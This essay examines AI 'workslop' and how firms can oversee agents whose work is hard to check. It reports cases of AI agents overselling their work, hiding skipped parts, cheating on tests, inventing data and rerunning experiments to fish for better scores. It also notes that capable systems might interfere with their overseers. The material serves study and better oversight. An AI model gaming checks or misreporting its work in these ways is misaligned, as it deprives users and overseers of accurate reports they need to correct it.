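Their evidence was an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a coaching company that sells its services as a remedy. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of the workers had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if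 the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop, since applying it to all 10,000 employees would give $22 million a year.

Another survey of US desk workers found similar rates. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding that 38% had received workslop, and that those workers spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. That is about 2% of a full-time worker's month, or less than 1% averaged over all workers. Neither survey shows how much of this time AI has added, because people also send each other poor work they wrote themselves.

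Skipping the check can save the firm time, depending on how many people read each report. For 100 of the 60-minute reports, a 30-minute check of each that finds 80% of the bad ones takes 50 hours and leads to 16 hours of rewriting. Skipping it saves the sender those 66 hours but lets 16 more bad reports reach their readers. If each bad report takes up two hours of each reader's time, as in BetterUp's survey, one reader per report loses 32 hours in total, and the firm saves 34 hours overall. With three readers per report, they lose 96 hours, and the firm loses 30 hours overall. A survey of senders alone would count all 66 hours as a gain in both cases. *AI Debt* argues that firms should measure the effect of AI on a whole workflow, because the person who creates the burden is often not the one who bears it.

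Readers also take longer to check work than its sender would. The consultancy's employee has the export and the prompt, but the client receives only the two tidy pages of summary. Choudhuri and colleagues describe how recipients search undeclared AI work for signs that a person reviewed it, and may take stock phrases as evidence of neglect. They surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Of those who answered a question about good and bad practice, 63.6% said senders should read and verify AI-supported work before passing it on. The researchers call one of the rules behind such answers "Your saving is the reader's bill". Adding "please verify" to the message doesn't satisfy this rule, because the reader still has to do the checking.

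Many people who send AI-made work don't check it first. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports a global survey in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. In Glean's survey, 41% said they sometimes deliver AI-made work that they couldn't explain if asked.

The checking often falls to someone who is paid more. Fahn and Li argue that a firm's most valuable contributors will spend less time drafting and more time judging whether claims are sound. If a junior employee who costs $40 an hour saves an hour, but a partner who costs $200 an hour then spends 15 minutes sorting out the result, the firm saves $40 but spends $50. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, about 40% of workslop passes between colleagues at the same level,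 and 18% goes from employees to their managers.

In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang (2026) warn that expert reviewers may resign under this load. Their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work faster. Checking would then appear more efficient while more errors got through.

Some firms pay outsiders to clean up AI-generated work. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports growing demand for this service on freelance marketplaces. Firms can see the cost on a freelancer's invoice, but the time their own employees spend on cleanup rarely appears in any accounts.

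Workslop does hurt the sender's reputation when readers notice it. About half of the people in the BetterUp survey thought colleagues who had sent them workslop were less creative, capable or reliable, according to Fortune (2025), and a third told their teammates about it. Senders therefore have a reason to check for faults that readers will see, such as a summary that makes no sense, but little reason to look for an omission like the note on page 31. A client wouldn't notice that omission and so wouldn't report it as workslop in a survey.

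## Overseeing agents whose output cannot be fully checked

If a grader can't tell thorough work from work that only looks thorough, training can reward the second kind more. Suppose a developer trains an agent to summarise sales exports. The agent earns 1 point for each summary the grader accepts and loses 0.2 points for the extra computing that a full read takes. An agent that reads everything and always gets the summary right earns 0.8 points. An agent that skims gets half of its summaries wrong and earns, on average,

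1 − 0.5 × f

where f is the share of faulty summaries that the grader rejects. Skimming therefore pays better whenever the grader rejects fewer than 40% of them. The numbers are invented, but in several experiments professionals found less than 40% of the errors planted in AI-made work.

Offices add to this pressure, because a manager choosing between two agents will probably keep the one whose reports seem to need fewer corrections, and that may be the one that hides its gaps better. The developer never hears about the faults the manager missed, so nobody corrects them. This can happen without anyone intending it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training models for people's approval was enough to make their wrong answers more convincing.

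### Greenblatt's case that models oversell their work

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that models already oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while reporting that they have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He calls it "apparent-success-seeking" and counts it as misalignment, meaning that the model pursues something other than what its developers and users want. He blames it mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He suspects it is a collection of habits that happened to score well in training, and doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan to deceive anyone.

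Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, and it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure would also have been hard to detect with a program. Another time, an agent ran a script to set up new computers and said the job was done, although the script had reported errors. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work properly and asked about it, the agent already knew the script had failed.

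In a third case, Greenblatt asked a model to merge several solutions to a problem and describe how they differed. One solution had got its high score by cheating. The model didn't mention this, and Greenblatt spent time refining the merged version before he realised. As soon as he asked about cheating, the model confirmed it.

This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says his way of working probably makes the problem more common. He often leaves agents running for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He also often finds it hard to tell whether a model was misaligned or simply not capable enough. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, for tasks as hard relative to the models' abilities as his were then. He thought the problem was very likely to persist on work where experts often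 disagree and a quick human check doesn't help much.

That last category includes much of AI safety research, which is why Greenblatt considers the problem dangerous. He expects people to hand much of this research over to AI systems, perhaps in a hurry. If those systems produce weak arguments that look strong, the researchers relying on them may not notice. He calls this future "Slopolis" and says his concern is close to one raised by John Wentworth. He also thinks much more capable systems with the same tendency might interfere with the people overseeing them, because that could be the surest way to appear successful.

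### Replies to Greenblatt

In the discussion below the post, an employee of an AI company accepted the examples and said the problem was more common than they had thought, but still defended calling current models "pretty aligned". A few years ago, many researchers feared that models this capable would pursue harmful goals of their own, work against their own training, and take deliberate steps to cover up mistakes. The employee sees little sign of this in current models, which generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Overselling out of habit is also easier to detect and measure than strategic overselling would be.

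Greenblatt agreed with much of this but found it less reassuring, because he had never expected models at this level to scheme. He thinks he would have put the chance at about 2%. The two also agree that current models aren't aligned enough to take over alignment research. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the same view and adds that nobody can wait for AI to solve the problem, because companies keep using it for higher-stakes work.

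If models usually admit their mistakes when asked, asking is a quick way to check their work. The partner at the consultancy could ask the agent whether it read all 40 pages of the export. An admission is useful, but a denial is weak evidence that the work is sound. Another commenter quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude's help. Claude had left one source of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve to make it look better, but it reported no mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look for them.

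Asking the agent also fails if it hasn't detected its own mistake. An honest agent that misunderstood the note on page 31 would still confirm that its summary was complete. One commenter suggests that this could become a more serious problem than overselling, which developers can see and may train away. That would leave models that try hard but still produce bad work, which they and their readers mistake for good work.

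Others doubted that the problem is specific to AI, because employees in large organisations also exaggerate their achievements, and a developer can retrain a model more cheaply than an employer can change its workers' habits. One commenter said that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was already better at finishing whole tasks. But developers can only retrain a model to avoid faults that somebody has noticed. Greenblatt expects the visible versions of the problem to improve fairly quickly for commercial reasons, but is more doubtful about the less visible ones.

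### What agents say about their own work

Newer models have also misreported their work in controlled tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way of training a language model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

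Both agents reported better results than this. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. The scores of such runs vary by chance, so the best one could make a useless method look like an improvement. If chance moves a score by about one point in either direction (a standard deviation of 1), the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's final report omitted its own reruns.

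The reports also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. The consultancy's summary, in which every sentence is true, misleads in the same way. Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves.

When METR, which evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up (METR, 2026). The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. These tasks had automatic tests, so automatic tests aren't enough to verify the work if an agent can pass them without doing it.

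*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agent systems on 16 ordinary office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse. Some invented data to deliver a plausible result. Others couldn't read a file the user had provided and looked for a different one. Freelancers who used AI to help with parts of their usual process worked 24.3% faster, while those who had it automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because of checking and debugging.

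The agents in that study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models probably invent data less often. But on AutomationBench, models reported success in most of their failed attempts, which suggests that an agent's statement that it has finished is still weak evidence that it has.

### Splitting the work into parts

A manager can make some hard-to-check work easier to check by dividing it up. The consultancy could first have an agent label every note in the export as a complaint, a departing customer or something else. If the agent labels 15 notes as departures, a person can read all 15 in a few minutes, then read a random sample of the rest to see whether the agent missed any. The agent would write the summary only after this check, when the reviewer already knows which customers it has to mention. Greenblatt also found that agents were more likely to finish their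 work when a planning agent split it into smaller tasks.

However, each part can pass its own check while the whole fails. The table, the summary and the deck could each go to a different agent and reviewer, and perhaps none of them would be responsible for telling the client about the departing customer.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in teams of software agents. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant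 treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

A single agent chose safety more often than a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

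Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review the work. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap. The most reliable approach was for the manager to write a document on what safety required and to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

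The likely explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was harming patients, and try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The safety document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it seems to have worked differently, by making them more cautious in general.

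The results were less clear on a second programming task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. The study also used only Claude models, and it measured how agents trade safety against cost, not how many errors they make. In a third set of tests, though, teams wrote consulting proposals, which are closer to office work. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead again raised the team's work to at least the single agent's standard, according to an AI judge.

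For the consultancy, this suggests giving one agent the export, all four documents, a list of what the client must learn, and permission to change anything. A person still has to write the list. Someone at the firm should also be responsible for the whole package, because people in groups leave problems to one another too.

### Second agents and written records

A second agent that reviews finished work needs precise instructions. Greenblatt found that reviewers gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work, but missed much more cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for. They also tended to believe confident write-ups. By his own rough estimate, using reviewers and instructions designed for his projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He expects a general-purpose set-up would have done worse.

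Reviewers can reduce the influence of an agent's summary by listing the important facts in the sources before they read it. This method helped AI judges find omissions in medical notes.

Records are useful because they don't depend on the agent's own account of its work. Epoch learned about the repeated training runs from the agents' transcripts, which are full logs of what each agent did. A firm that keeps similar logs should have the software record them automatically rather than rely on the agent to list its steps.

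The main limit on reviewing an agent's logs is the reader's time, since the logs of a long project may take longer to read than the project would have taken to do by hand. A program can extract specific facts from the logs, such as how many versions of a forecast the agent produced before choosing one. That count would have exposed the reruns at Epoch.

### What a clean audit proves

A firm that can't check everything can check a random sample thoroughly. Suppose the consultancy's agent writes 2,000 emails a month, and an auditor examines 100 of them with the files open. If a share r of the emails contain a serious error and the auditor finds a share d of those, the chance of finding nothing in n emails is

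(1 − r × d)^n

If an auditor who catches every error finds none in a sample of 100 emails, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, that upper limit rises to about 5%.

| Share of errors the auditor finds | Highest likely error rate after 100 clean emails | Clean emails needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 300 |
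| 60% | 5% | 500 |
| 30% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 30% | 3,000 |

The lower rows matter because reviewers have found as few as a tenth of some kinds of error, mostly omissions and discrepancies with another document. An auditor who reads only the emails can show that they contain few false statements but learn almost nothing about what they leave out. The firm can estimate its auditor's detection rate by planting known errors in some of the emails, and it should do this separately for false statements and omissions.

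Even a rate below 3% may be too high, since at 2% the agent would send 40 faulty emails a month. The result holds only for emails like those in the sample, so the firm has to repeat the sampling when it changes the model or takes on a very different kind of client. Since a mistaken promise to a client can do more harm than a wrong meeting time, it makes sense to sample more heavily from emails that contain commitments and calculate their error rate separately.

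Auditing 100 emails at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. Auditing only 20 summaries against the full export takes 65 hours, at the 195 minutes each assumed earlier. Even if a perfect auditor found no errors in those 20, the error rate could still be as high as 14%.

Audits also stop few errors directly. Auditing one summary in ten at 195 minutes each takes about as much time as giving every summary a 20-minute check. In the earlier example, the quick check finds 30% of the bad summaries. The audit finds 80% of the bad summaries in its sample, which is only 8% of all the bad summaries. But the audit shows the firm how often the agent fails and at what, so the firm can change the instructions for every later summary.

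The best reviewer of an agent's work is someone who has done the same job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. But the researchers who wrote the papers, who knew from their own work what progress would look like, rejected both results because the agents had made little progress on the questions. A reviewer who only checked that the code ran would have missed the lack of progress.

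### Scoring advice when the results arrive

Some work is hard to check when it is delivered but easier to check later. A commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that a strategy memo becomes much easier to judge after six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. For this to work, a firm has to ask for predictions that can fail. "The western region has potential" is too vague to be proved wrong, but the firm can score "There is a 70% chance that western sales will exceed $1.5 million next year" when the accounts come in.

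A single forecast shows very little about an agent's reliability, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. A firm needs about 45 forecasts of 70% to tell an agent whose forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose forecasts come true half the time. A consultancy that makes ten such forecasts a year would need more than four years to collect them, and by then it would be using a different model.

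The firm could shorten the wait by keeping old data exports and having each new model redo the forecasts of earlier years, whose results are already known. The client's sales figures are private, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data, although that data may cover a wet spring or a recession that affected them. Like any comparison with actual results, this works better for forecasts than for advice.

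### Keeping unchecked work reversible

If a firm can't find an agent's errors in time, it can at least limit what they cost. Suppose the agent's unchecked recommendations are wrong one time in five. If the firm orders $2,000 of spare parts on the agent's advice and can return them for a $100 fee, the average loss is $20. For a warehouse lease that would lose $300,000 if the advice were wrong, the average loss is $60,000. Only the lease justifies days of checking, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases.

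No study described here has measured how much this rule reduces harm. The rule depends on somebody noticing the mistake while there is still time to undo it. A lease with a 30-day cancellation period offers little protection if the firm doesn't notice the loss of the departing customer's orders for three months. A firm should therefore consider how long an error would take to appear as well as how long it has to reverse the decision.

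Small reversible steps can also add up to something permanent. The client could cancel any one order for spare parts, but if the agent has overestimated demand all year, the warehouse will be full by December. Nobody can take back an email, so the consultancy might let the agent send meeting confirmations unchecked but hold anything that contains a promise, a price or bad news.

### What a signature is worth

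Many firms rely on a person to approve the agent's work before it goes out. Suppose one in five summaries has a serious fault, and the reviewer approves all the sound ones. A reviewer who catches half of the faulty summaries lowers the share of faulty ones among those approved from 20% to 11%. One who catches a quarter lowers it to 16%, and one who catches a tenth, as may happen with omissions, lowers it only to 18%. Catch rates of a half and a quarter match what professionals typically achieved when they reviewed AI-made work in experiments. Approval therefore removes some of the risk, but a client who assumes an approved summary is correct will be wrong fairly often.

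A signature also settles who is responsible. Catalini and colleagues describe a "sandwich" in which people decide what to do, machines do it, and people check the result and accept liability. They warn that this last layer is thin and overstretched. Liability gives the reviewer's firm a reason to check carefully and the client a way to recover its losses, but it doesn't give the reviewer more time. A reviewer who must approve 200 documents in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

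The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that filter job applications or evaluate employees, but generally not those that write client summaries, slide decks or emails. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, overrule its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

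The Act originally applied these duties to hiring and staff evaluation from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an employer needs to confirm which date now applies to its system.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must find. An employer could appoint a trained recruiter, warn her about automation bias and give her the power to overrule the agent, but she might still miss most of its mistakes. She also can't overrule a rejection she never sees, so she has to review some of the applicants the agent turned down, preferably before she knows how it rated them.
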